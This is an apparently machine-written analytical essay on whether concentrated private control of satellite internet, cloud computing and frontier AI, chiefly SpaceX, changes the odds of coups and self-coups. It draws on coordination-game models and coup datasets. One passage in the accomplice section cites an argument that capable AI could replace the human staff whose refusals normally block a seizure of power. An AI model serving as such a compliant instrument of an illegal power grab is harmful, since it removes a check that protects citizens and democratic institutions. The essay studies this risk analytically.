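# Private control of AI and communications infrastructure as a resource for coups

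## What a coup is, and which private systems are in question

A coup d'état is an illegal and usually quick attempt by people inside the state, or by another elite, to remove whoever governs it. Both those who attempt a coup and those who resist it rely on systems that carry orders and news. A few companies now run many of those systems: satellite internet, cloud computing and frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. One of these companies, SpaceX, operates more than half of the active satellites in orbit and has a large AI division. Its founder, Elon Musk, holds more than four-fifths of the votes in the company. Lawyers, security analysts and politicians have begun to ask how much political power comes with such ownership, including whether it makes a state easier to seize or a ruler harder to remove.

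### Coups and their relatives

Political scientists disagreed for decades about what counts as a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier studies and defined coup attempts as illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. Under this definition, Nepalese police who rose against their officers over food rations were staging a mutiny, because they did not challenge the prime minister. A Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 was applying legal pressure. Nobody has to die, and the plotters need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt in 1962, which failed because he could not win enough support in the army. Foreigners may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but they may not be the main actors, so the Tanzanian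 army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 counts as an invasion.

Powell and Thyne count only coup attempts made by state insiders, so their data would leave out a businessman who tried to take over a country with his own employees and no minister or officer on his side. They excluded 18 candidate events because foreign governments or mercenaries had carried them out. A definition suited to private infrastructure must also include elites outside the state.

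In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power, for example by closing the legislature. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024. A Seoul court ruled that he had meant to paralyze the National Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out of their count, so figures on coups usually exclude them.

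Executive aggrandizement is a slower process in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office bit by bit, often by formally legal steps. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* counts interference with legislatures, courts and the independence of the civil service as part of it. In El Salvador, legislators loyal to President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, and the new judges then allowed him to run for a second consecutive term. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo coined the term, and *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (Cleary and Öztürk 2022) follows her in separating aggrandizement from military coups and from self-coups like Alberto Fujimori's in Peru. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* reports that self-coups and open-ended military coups have become rarer since the Cold War, while aggrandizement has become more common. This matters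 for companies because the orders they receive from such a leader can be formally legal too.

Entrenchment means making those who already hold power hard to remove, whether by election, court, revolt or coup. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) deals more narrowly with how incumbents shield themselves and their policies from normal democratic change. It distinguishes formal entrenchment, through the rules for elections and for amending laws, from functional entrenchment, through ordinary policies that happen to keep the incumbents' side strong. On the labor-law blog OnLabor, Sachs gave the example of white conservatives in the American South of the 1940s, who used restrictive labor law to stay in office. If private infrastructure entrenches anyone, it will mostly do so functionally, without changing the election rules.

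Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. A common method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler keeps armed forces outside the regular army's command that could resist the army. Saudi Arabia's kings have done this with their National Guard.

Some of these terms concern getting power and others concern keeping it, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that test the Soviet plotters of 1991 failed, since they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 succeeded, although they then held elections in which no member of the military could run. Success by this test does not imply a long rule. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a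 doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, found that leaders who came in by coup stayed in power for less time than leaders who extended their own rule by self-coup, presumably in part because incumbents already control the police and the treasury. Still, a technology could be useless for seizing power but very useful for keeping it, as mass surveillance might be.

### What private control means

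Private control is a company's practical ability to grant, alter or cut a service, regardless of who should decide under the law or the contract. To find out who has it, one has to identify who can technically change the service, who may lawfully order a change, and who has the votes in the company to replace managers who refuse, since these are often different people.

Alina Utrata's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) gives an example of the gap between ability and authority. In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body inside the US government, whose staff tried to take over the computer systems of dozens of federal agencies. Utrata points out that control of those systems might have let Musk or President Trump stop Treasury payments at the push of a button, even though Congress had lawfully appropriated the money. The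 payments would have stopped despite the law, at least until a court acted.

She also argues that satellites differ from older infrastructure, because a government could seize trains or send soldiers into a telegraph station, but Ukraine could not seize a network in orbit. This is true of Ukraine and nearly every other country, since their courts and police cannot reach the people who can change the service. It is much less true of the United States, where SpaceX has its headquarters, its factories and most of its engineers.

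### Who runs what in late 2026

SpaceX sells Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, and Starshield, a version for governments and armed forces that runs on the same network. At the end of September 2026, Starlink had 11,100 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million subscribers, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. It had added 900 satellites and 1.6 million subscribers in the previous three months.

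Estimates of Starlink's share of satellites vary with which satellites are counted. GeekWire's *Elon Musk says Starlink could deliver most of the world's internet* put it at about 75% of active satellites that can maneuver, when the fleet had roughly 9,600 satellites. Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race* put it at around 60% of all active satellites, which numbered some 10,000 by 2024. Neither figure measures how much any one government depends on the network. A better hint is that business and government customers accounted for more than 40% of Starlink's sales in the second quarter of 2026, as GeekWire also reported.

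Starlink's rivals are well behind. Amazon is building a constellation called Amazon Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), and the European Union is investing in one called IRIS². In *Who Holds the Switch?*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Nikola Lunić (2026) judges that dependence on Starlink has grown faster than anyone can build alternatives.

SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, by the company's own account in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders alone elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, puts Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4%, or 82.3%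 if the banks that handled the sale used their full option to buy extra shares. They did, so 82.3% is the better figure. The 85.1% in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) is his share before the sale.

Musk's hold on the top job is tighter than the percentage suggests, because only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he controls the Class B votes. Fortune (May 2026) reported a letter of protest from fund overseers, who observed that he can lose his position only by voting against himself. Other shareholders can't obstruct him, but regulators, courts, customers and his own staff still can.

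The same voting control extends to a large AI business. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, and with it the social network X, which xAI had bought the year before. *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that by the third quarter the AI segment, now named "Super Intelligence", had overtaken Starlink in the company's results. Musk was also considering merging SpaceX with Tesla, his car and robot maker, according to *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026).

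Frontier AI is less concentrated than satellite internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public, and SpaceX and several Chinese developers compete with them. But these companies are not fully independent of one another. Axios reported that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A dispute between the two could in principle affect whether Anthropic can run its models. Governments also increasingly rent their computing from a few American cloud providers. Utrata thinks this reliance is far more dangerous than reliance on satellites, because hospitals, ports, railroads and financial markets would suffer if a major provider collapsed.

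SpaceX also depends on the US government, which accounts for about a fifth of its business, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. This means the government also has something to withhold.

### How a company could matter

The most discussed scenario is the owner-led route, in which the owners or managers of infrastructure use it to take state power themselves. It has distant precedents in the trading corporations of the imperial age. Utrata writes that these corporations built or bought the infrastructure that societies depended on and used that dependence to negotiate concessions, and that the British state eventually had to annex the East India Company. A modern owner who controlled a network would still need police and tax officials to cooperate.

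In the ruler-led route, someone who already holds office uses privately run infrastructure to seize or keep power, either with the company's help or by compelling it. The company's freedom to refuse is a safeguard here, which is easy to overlook when writing about military dependence. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. Lunić treats this as a problem because a procurement decision had to wait for judges. Someone worried about self-coups would look much more favorably on a supplier that can refuse the executive and a court that hears the case.

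The owner of a private system and the country's ruler may also be allies, or even colleagues, as Musk and Trump were in 2025. It can then be hard to tell which of them is using the other. Leaked State Department documents, which Utrata discusses, showed that Secretary of State Marco Rubio pressed officials to seek approvals for satellite services during trade talks, often naming Starlink. Lesotho licensed Starlink after Trump imposed 50% tariffs on the country.

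A company with no wish to govern can also tip a struggle through service restriction, which means slowing, limiting or cutting a service for some users or places. PBS News' *How Elon Musk gained so much power over U.S. security interests* (2026) covered October 2026 reports that Musk had ordered a slowdown of Ukraine's Starshield systems, a restriction of this kind in a war between states. In a coup, the operator would be choosing between a government and its challengers. A foreign government may also influence the owner's choice. Chinese authorities froze Tesla's plans to expand its Shanghai factory, citing data security concerns tied to Starlink's rollout over Ukraine, and Lunić expects Beijing to use such commercial exposure as leverage in any conflict over Taiwan.

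Keeping a service on can matter as much as cutting it. In *How Elon Musk Could Turn National Governments Into Potemkin Powers*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat argues that satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones will let people bypass national networks and the licensing and monitoring that governments use to control communications. If so, citizens might still be able to talk to each other after a ruler shut down the phone network during a self-coup, provided that the satellite operator allowed it. Tugendhat concedes that the technology is not ready yet. He also thinks that local licensing will become irrelevant. The Lesotho episode counts against that, at least for now, because American officials would hardly have pressed for licenses that Starlink could do without.

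### When a provider has leverage over a state

Governments have bought weapons from private contractors for centuries without losing control of their wars. Lunić proposes that a supplier gains "switch power" only when four conditions hold at once: the service is central to the operation, no comparable substitute exists, no substitute can be deployed in time, and the provider can decide access, price, coverage or terms of use for itself.

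His test case is a Ukrainian attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet off Crimea in 2022. The naval drones depended on Starlink for navigation, command and targeting, so the service was central. Ukraine had nothing comparable and could not have fielded a replacement before the attack. Musk declined to activate the service, and no government or alliance could make him do so at once. All four conditions held, and Ukraine could only try to persuade him. In Utrata's account, Musk instead disabled a connection the attackers were already using. The difference matters for judging Musk's conduct, but he had discretion in both accounts.

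A provider loses most of its leverage if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, a ministry that keeps Starlink as a backup to its fiber cables would barely notice if SpaceX refused service. When the conditions do hold, the provider can profit from them without cutting off service. SpaceX reportedly raised its prices for military satellite services during the American operations against Iran in 2026, and the Pentagon paid the higher prices.

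Lunić had wars in mind, but a coup may be decided in a few days. In that case, the condition about time is almost always met, because nobody can build a satellite network or move a ministry to another cloud provider that quickly. Centrality is much more doubtful, because officers in a single capital can telephone each other over ordinary networks or drive across town. A provider with great leverage over an army at the front could therefore have very little over the same army's barracks at home.

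### The question

Whether private companies have power over states is not in serious dispute. What remains open is whether concentrated private control, compared with a world of many suppliers or of public ownership, changes the chance that someone tries to seize power, that the attempt succeeds, or that the new arrangement lasts. The overall chance of a lasting seizure is the product of the three:

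chance of an attempt × chance of success, given an attempt × chance of lasting, given success

The frequency of coup attempts and their success rate can move in opposite directions. If a dominant network made attempts half as common but each one twice as likely to succeed, the number of successful coups would stay the same. Someone who looked only at attempts, or only at success rates, would wrongly conclude that this number had changed.

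The assessment of private control depends just as much on the alternative it is compared with. Under public ownership, whoever governs can cut off service. That should help a government resist plotters in its own army, but it should equally help a president silence the legislature, since no outside company can refuse. With many suppliers, a ruler or a plotter has to win over or coerce more firms, and those who lose one service can turn to another. But a small supplier with one large government customer is less able to refuse an order than SpaceX is.

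## Theory: why coups depend on expectations and on many people's cooperation

Most of the officers who decide whether a coup succeeds had no part in planning it. They learn of it once it has started and have a few hours to choose a side, usually without knowing what their colleagues will do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines how they choose, using about 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He concludes that officers mainly want to end up on the winning side without fighting their own army. A coup therefore tends to succeed once enough of them believe it will.

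### Coups as coordination games

Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. An officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them if he expects other officers to, because resisting alone would get his soldiers killed without stopping the coup.

To join a coup, each officer has to hear that it is winning and believe that the other officers have heard it too. Theorists call this common knowledge, and a radio or television broadcast creates it because everyone in the barracks hears the same thing at the same time. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh used this idea to explain why Juan Guaidó failed to bring over Venezuela's army in 2019. Guaidó announced his uprising on Twitter, where a commander could not tell how many other commanders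 had seen it. Singh estimates in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that a viral tweet reaches about 2% of the population over five days.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates an older view of coups as small battles with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook that emphasizes secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh replies that both sides want to rule the country afterwards and so avoid heavy fighting. He thinks force matters largely as evidence. A colonel who sees tanks outside a ministry, for example, learns that some soldiers are obeying the plotters. Luttwak's view overlaps with Singh's, since he describes a coup as politics that needs "guns as an aid to persuasion".

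Other scholars start with soldiers' motives. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, quote the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who held that the army's corporate interests at least partly motivate the great majority of coups. That could be true without explaining which coups succeed. Most of the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with the side they finally took.

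Singh's statistics fit his theory, but they also fit other explanations. Coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, and Singh attributes this to the generals' credibility. Sutton (2016) objects in a review that generals also command more troops, so their higher success rate may simply reflect greater force.

Orbach's objection concerns where expectations come from. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Their claim lost credibility once it emerged that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, some generals sympathized with the rebel officers until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Both episodes still look like coordination games, but ones in which ideology had largely determined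 what people expected of each other. They count against Singh's stronger claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz adds that several coups failed even though the plotters controlled the national broadcaster.

### When joining pays

A small example shows how much depends on belief. A commander must either join a coup or stay loyal, with these payoffs:

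| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joins | +1 | −3 |
| Stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

Let p be the commander's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. On average, joining is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and staying loyal is worth −p. Joining is better when 4p − 3 > −p, which means p > 0.6. A lighter punishment lowers the threshold. If joining a failed coup lost him 1 point instead of 3, he would join whenever p was above one third.

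If every commander faces these payoffs and the coup succeeds when most of them join, the same army, with the same weapons and complaints, can either stage a coup or stay loyal. When each commander expects the others to join, p is close to 1 and they all join. When each expects the others to stay loyal, p is close to 0 and none do. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) adds that a regime that has survived past attempts is known to be fairly strong. Officers may then leave it alone however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do the same.

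Grievances don't affect the commander's choice if the coup's outcome doesn't depend on him. Suppose he hates the government and would gain 5 extra points from its fall. He gains them whenever the coup succeeds, whether or not he joined, so they add the same amount to both options and the threshold stays at 0.6. Now suppose his support raises the chance of success by 0.2, and let p be the chance without him. A commander with no preference between the governments joins when p is above 0.44, and one who hates the government joins when p is above 0.24. So grievances should matter a good deal for the generals who start coups and much less for the colonels who have to react to them, which would reconcile Nordlinger's claim with what officers told Singh.

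A broadcast works by raising p, the commander's estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed. Suppose he starts at 0.4 and therefore stays loyal. He thinks that 80% of successful plots manage a credible broadcast, and 20% of failed ones do. If he hears one, Bayes' rule raises his estimate to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73, and he joins. If the other commanders reason the same way, they join too, and the coup succeeds even if the announcement was a bluff. But a message that failing plots can send almost as easily as successful ones would barely change his estimate.

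A blackout prevents the president from correcting that belief. Suppose that 90% of presidents who survive a coup address the country in the first hours, compared with 30% of those who fall. If the president appears after the plotters' broadcast, the commander's estimate that the coup will succeed drops from 0.73 to 0.47, and he becomes loyal again. If a blackout keeps the president off the air, the estimate stays at 0.73.

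A blackout can also hurt the plotters. If the networks are working and the president still says nothing, the commander's estimate rises to about 0.95, because a president in control would probably have spoken. But if the commander knows the lines are down, he can infer very little from the silence. Singh similarly said in the GZERO Media interview that Venezuela's President Nicolás Maduro looked weak because he took 12 hours to appear on television.

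These figures are invented, and real officers do not calculate like this. But the example does show that a blackout without a credible claim of victory would leave the commander at 0.4, still loyal. The effect of a blackout also depends on who he thinks ordered it. If he believes only the government can shut the network down, he would take a blackout as a sign that the government is still in charge.

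### Protest, free media and what elites learn

Elites also struggle to coordinate before a coup starts, since a general who sounds out a colleague may be talking to an informer. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model how street protest helps them coordinate. A protest makes public what many citizens privately think of the government, so each general learns something about the government's support and knows that the other generals have learned it too. Elites therefore "overreact", giving a protest more weight than its information about the government alone would justify. Casper and Tyson's model suggests that protests help elite coordination more where the media are free, and their data support this.

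Barberà and Jackson (2016) show that, because protesting takes effort and carries risk, a protest can reveal how many people are willing to take part in a revolt, while easier forms of communication, such as social media posts, may not. A network that carries only opinions should therefore matter less to a general than one that carries pictures of a large protest.

Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin reach nearly the opposite conclusion about who benefits from free media in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*. In their model, citizens may protest to remove a ruler or to restore him after a coup, but they will not protest to restore a ruler they think is probably bad. An unpopular ruler may therefore want a partly free press, because good news about him might reach citizens and make a coup too risky for his officers. Their examples include the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the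 Soviet public learned of only after it was complete, and the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, whose supporters were protesting on the first evening.

The two models mostly deal with different stages of a coup. Open media can help elites agree to start one and then help citizens undo it. The models conflict over the number of attempts, which free media raise in Casper and Tyson's model and can lower in the other through deterrence. Casper and Tyson have the better evidence because they tested their prediction across countries, but their result concerns coups that follow protests and would not rule out deterrence at other times.

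### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the problem for democracies as wanting a military that can do anything civilians ask but does only what they authorize.

Acemoglu and colleagues model a rich elite that builds an army to hold off democracy. The elite can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or it can save the money and risk a takeover. If democracy comes anyway, the new government also risks a takeover, because the soldiers expect it to cut the army down as soon as it can and it can't credibly promise not to. A foreign enemy makes that promise more believable, because a democracy that needs its army has a reason to keep paying it.

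*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes how dictators handle the same trade-off. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. It never overthrew them, but when protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army chief refused to help and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled. Egypt's rulers relied on the army for repression and gave it privileges in return. In *Contracting on Violence* (2013), Svolik predicts that armies will intervene most often when the threat of mass revolt is moderate, and finds this pattern in his data. A ruler facing little unrest can do without the army, and one facing a great deal gives it whatever it asks for. When the threat is moderate, the two sides bargain by threatening each other, and a misjudgment can lead the army to intervene.

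McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that, contrary to the usual argument, a serious outside threat makes seizing power less attractive, because a general who does so also inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose a general's army is three times as strong as the ruler's own guard, he already enjoys 0.4 of what a ruler enjoys, and he would lose 0.1 on the same scale by staging a coup. By their formula, he stays loyal if the outside enemy is at least 7.5 times as strong as the guard, and otherwise attempts a coup. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always keep the general loyal by limiting his resources, though this sometimes weakens the defense. In their model, coups happen only because the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does.

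Armies can also betray a ruler by standing aside, as Tunisia's did. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is mainly why dictators fear competent armies, which can often expect to survive a change of regime. All of these models reduce loyalty to payoffs. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, looks back on thirty years of American experience and puts much more weight on norms, which could keep an officer loyal even when he or she would benefit from a coup.

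### Why the number of accomplices matters

Anyone who seizes power needs other people to carry out orders, and each of them might refuse. David Hume, in a line that Svolik quotes, wrote that an emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

Suppose a plan needs n people, fails if even one refuses, and each person refuses independently with probability 0.02. The probability that everyone complies is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 13% for 100 people and 82% for 10. A technology that cut the number of people needed from 100 to 10 would therefore make full compliance about six times as likely, even if nobody became more obedient. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, argues in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that sufficiently capable AI could have this effect by replacing human staff.

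The assumption that people act independently is weak, because people in the same army or company have had similar training, hear the same news and watch one another. Tyson and Smith (2016) describe a related effect between groups, in which how well one group coordinates affects how well the other does, as when organized religious opposition helped secular groups coordinate during the Arab Spring.

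When refusals are correlated, reducing the number of accomplices may barely help the plotter. Suppose the average refusal rate is still 2%, but nine times out of ten the order looks legitimate and nobody refuses, while one time in ten it looks plainly criminal and each person refuses with probability 0.2. With 100 accomplices, everyone complies about 90% of the time, and with 10, about 91% of the time. The plotter's chances depend mainly on whether the order looks legitimate, and a president who declares an emergency has a large advantage over a businessman in making it look that way.

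Correlation can also work against the plotter. Suppose he can replace up to five refusers out of 100. If people refuse independently, he succeeds about 98% of the time, since more than five rarely refuse. If their refusals are correlated, he succeeds only about 90% of the time, because when people do refuse, around twenty refuse together. Assuming independence therefore overstates the protection that numbers provide when every person is indispensable, but understates it when a few can be replaced, which is probably more common.

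### What the models predict for concentrated private control

Plotters want to broadcast their own message and block the government's, and concentration of networks affects these two aims differently. Imagine five independent networks, each able to reach the whole army and each with an even chance of cooperating with the plotters. The plotters need only one network to broadcast their message, which they get about 97% of the time. To silence the president they need all five, which happens about 3% of the time. With a single network, both chances are 50%, so concentration makes the plotters less likely to be heard but about sixteen times as likely to silence the president.

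Luttwak observes that seizing the radio station gains plotters little now that even very small countries may have a dozen broadcasters and people get their news through social media. A dominant satellite or cloud provider would only partly undo this fragmentation. Its owner can cut people off, but carrying millions of separate conversations does not create common knowledge. A notice sent to every officer's phone at the same moment would come closer to a broadcast, provided the officers knew that everyone had received it and found it credible.

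The same models predict the opposite if the plotters cannot reach the provider, as is usual with satellites. If the network stays on, the president can show that he is free, and loyal commanders can find out that they are not alone. In the worked example, this brings the commander's estimate back down to 0.47. A channel outside the plotters' reach should therefore make ordinary military coups less likely to succeed. In a self-coup, it should help legislators, judges and reluctant officers instead, unless the operator sides with the president or has to obey him.

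The guardianship dilemma applies less well to infrastructure companies than to armies. McMahon and Slantchev concede that some military resources, such as submarines and fighter jets, may improve defense but be of little use in a coup. Satellite internet could be another such resource, since SpaceX can cut off a ministry but cannot occupy it. A company is more dangerous as a guardian that stands aside, as Paine describes, by refusing service when a government needs it. A company that earns a lot from the existing government has more to lose if that government falls, but the same income gives it a reason to go along with a self-coup.

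Concentration probably also makes engineers more likely to refuse or comply together. A hundred engineers at one company share managers, lawyers and a version of events, while a hundred engineers at ten companies in several countries do not. If the owner favors the plot and can make an order look routine, few engineers may refuse. If the owner opposes it, the plotters lose everything the company runs. The outcome therefore depends more on one person's decision, which could help either side. By the same reasoning, counterbalancing adds commanders whom the plotters must convince.

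An open network with an independent operator could increase the number of coup attempts while lowering their success rate. If Casper and Tyson are right, the network would spread news of protests, which would encourage elites to attempt a coup. Once a coup began, the network would help the defenders respond. Theory alone doesn't establish the size of either effect, so it cannot show whether such a network would lead to more or fewer successful coups.

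## Statistics: what the coup datasets show and leave out

Political scientists have been listing coups for more than half a century. Their datasets give the date and outcome of nearly every known attempt since the Second World War, and some also identify the plotters. They show where coups happen and how often they succeed, but offer much less evidence about private control of communications networks, because nobody recorded who ran them.

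### How the main datasets count coups

Powell and Thyne merged 14 existing lists and checked the resulting 1,259 alleged coups against news archives. They excluded the 64% that did not meet their definition, including 171 that they found no evidence had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly moved to take power, and 153 carried out by rebels with no help from inside the government. Their final dataset has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

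The count has since risen to more than 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). The working paper *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* puts it at 491, about half of them successful. The total may soon change again, since Powell announced in August 2026 that coming updates would lead to "substantial revisions".

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a much longer list, the *Coup d'État Project*, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The success rate in the Cline data is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them.

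The Cline list is also growing faster than new coups occur, because many of the added events are old. Cline Center (2020) listed 943 events. Of the 94 events that the Cline Center added in January 2025, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected.

Chin, Carter and Wright introduced a third dataset, Colpus, in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021) because no global dataset adequately recorded who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. Colpus separates coups that change the regime from coups that only reshuffle its leaders. Niger's 2023 coup, in which the commander of the presidential guard overthrew an elected president, changed the regime. Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022, in which one officer ousted another and the army went on ruling, looks more like a reshuffle. Communications networks probably matter less in a reshuffle, because the people who have to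 agree are mostly officers who already know each other.

*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) counts a coup as successful only if it substantially changes the leadership and the policies, and it covers only countries with more than 500,000 people. It therefore leaves out the Seychelles, where Powell and Thyne count a coup in 1977.

### One event under several definitions

On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election. Scott Althaus, the Cline Center's director, recalled in an interview that two days later his team could clearly see three of its five criteria for a coup (Ciciora 2022, *Political scientist looks back on event at the U.S. Capitol*). The center later classified the event as an attempted dissident coup, its label for attempts by discontented people not acting for the government or the army.

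In December 2022 the Cline Center (2022) added a second label, attempted auto-coup, its term for an attempted self-coup. Althaus told the Illinois News Bureau that the center did so because new evidence showed that President Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. Trump has denied wrongdoing.

The event therefore takes up one row in the Cline data but falls under two types, so adding up the types counts it twice. Under Powell and Thyne's definition it doesn't count, because the crowd's target was the legislature and the sitting president stood to gain. One event makes little difference in a list of 1,161, but it matters a great deal in a study of rich democracies, which have very few other cases.

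### Trends, and the coups of 2025 and 2026

Coup attempts have become much rarer. Powell and Thyne found the highest peak in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966, followed by smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Their data up to 2010 can be combined with later counts to give a rough picture of the whole period. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), use the same dataset and find 308 attempts between 1970 and 2023. Subtracting the totals from one another gives these approximate figures:

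| Period | Attempts | Attempts per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1969 | about 180 | 9 |
| 1970–2010 | about 275 | 7 |
| 2011–2023 | about 35 | under 3 |

The figures are rough because Powell and Thyne revise old entries, but the decline is far too large for revisions to explain.

The success rate has no such trend. It was 48% in Aya and Tucker's period, close to the rate for 1950–2010. Powell and Thyne found that it peaked around 1970 and 1980, declined until the turn of the century and then jumped, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. The decline in attempts coincided with the spread of private telecommunications, but the Cold War ended and many countries grew richer in the same decades, and these totals are not enough to separate the causes.

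Four events since the start of 2025 appear to fit Powell and Thyne's definition:

| Date | Country | Who acted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Madagascar | An army unit, after weeks of protest; Col. Michael Randrianirina took over | Succeeded |
| November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | Generals, a day before the expected election results | Succeeded |
| December 2025 | Benin | Soldiers under Lt. Col. Pascal Tigri | Failed |
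| August 2026 | Niger | Junior officers and frontline soldiers | Failed |

Niger is the doubtful case. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) reports that the soldiers tried to capture the presidential palace and the national television station before retreating to the military base at the airport. Powell provisionally recorded a coup attempt the same day. But three days after the shooting, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) judged that the public evidence showed an armed mutiny against strategic sites, but not yet an organized plan to take power.

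Looser lists for these two years have about a dozen entries, including alleged plots in Mali and Nigeria, a jihadist offensive in Mali, and the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude the plots because they never became open attempts, the offensive because rebels carried it out, and Maduro's capture because a foreign army did.

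### Rank, income and earlier coups

These four cases mildly support Singh's finding that generals succeed more often than junior officers, though they are too few to establish much. The generals in Guinea-Bissau succeeded, one of the two attempts by colonels succeeded, and the junior officers in Niger failed. Niger offers a useful comparison because the commander of its presidential guard had succeeded three years earlier.

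Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, explains in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that junior officers try anyway because they suffer the effects of a war against jihadists that is going badly and have little say in how the junta fights it. This account of their motives fits Singh's pattern in which coups succeed if the officers with the strongest grievances are often the least able to win.

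An infrastructure owner has no rank, and would lack both the troops and, probably, the credibility with officers that may explain the generals' success.

Coups are mostly a problem of poorer countries. Of the 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset, 169 were in Africa, 145 in the Americas and 12 in Europe. Aya and Tucker estimate that a coup lowers economic growth in the same year by about 2.3 percentage points. But growth was already weak in the year before a coup, averaging 2.7% compared with 4.0% in the same countries in ordinary years, so weak economies are probably both a cause and a result of coups.

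Holding elections is not enough to protect a government from a coup. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists military seizures since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon. The soldiers removed elected presidents in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, but also a fellow officer in Burkina Faso and the head of a family that had ruled Gabon for more than half a century. These countries lacked a long record of peaceful transfers of power. Countries with such a record also tend to be rich, so it is hard to tell how much protection comes from the record and how much from wealth.

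Earlier coups are one of the better predictors of new ones. Aya and Tucker's 308 attempts fell in only 251 country-years (one country observed for one year). If the attempts had been spread at random among the 94 countries where Powell and Thyne found any, they would have fallen in about 299 country-years, so attempts cluster in particular places and times. Some attempts lead directly to others, as when allies of a fallen government try to retake power. Lasting weaknesses also make some countries prone to repeated attempts.

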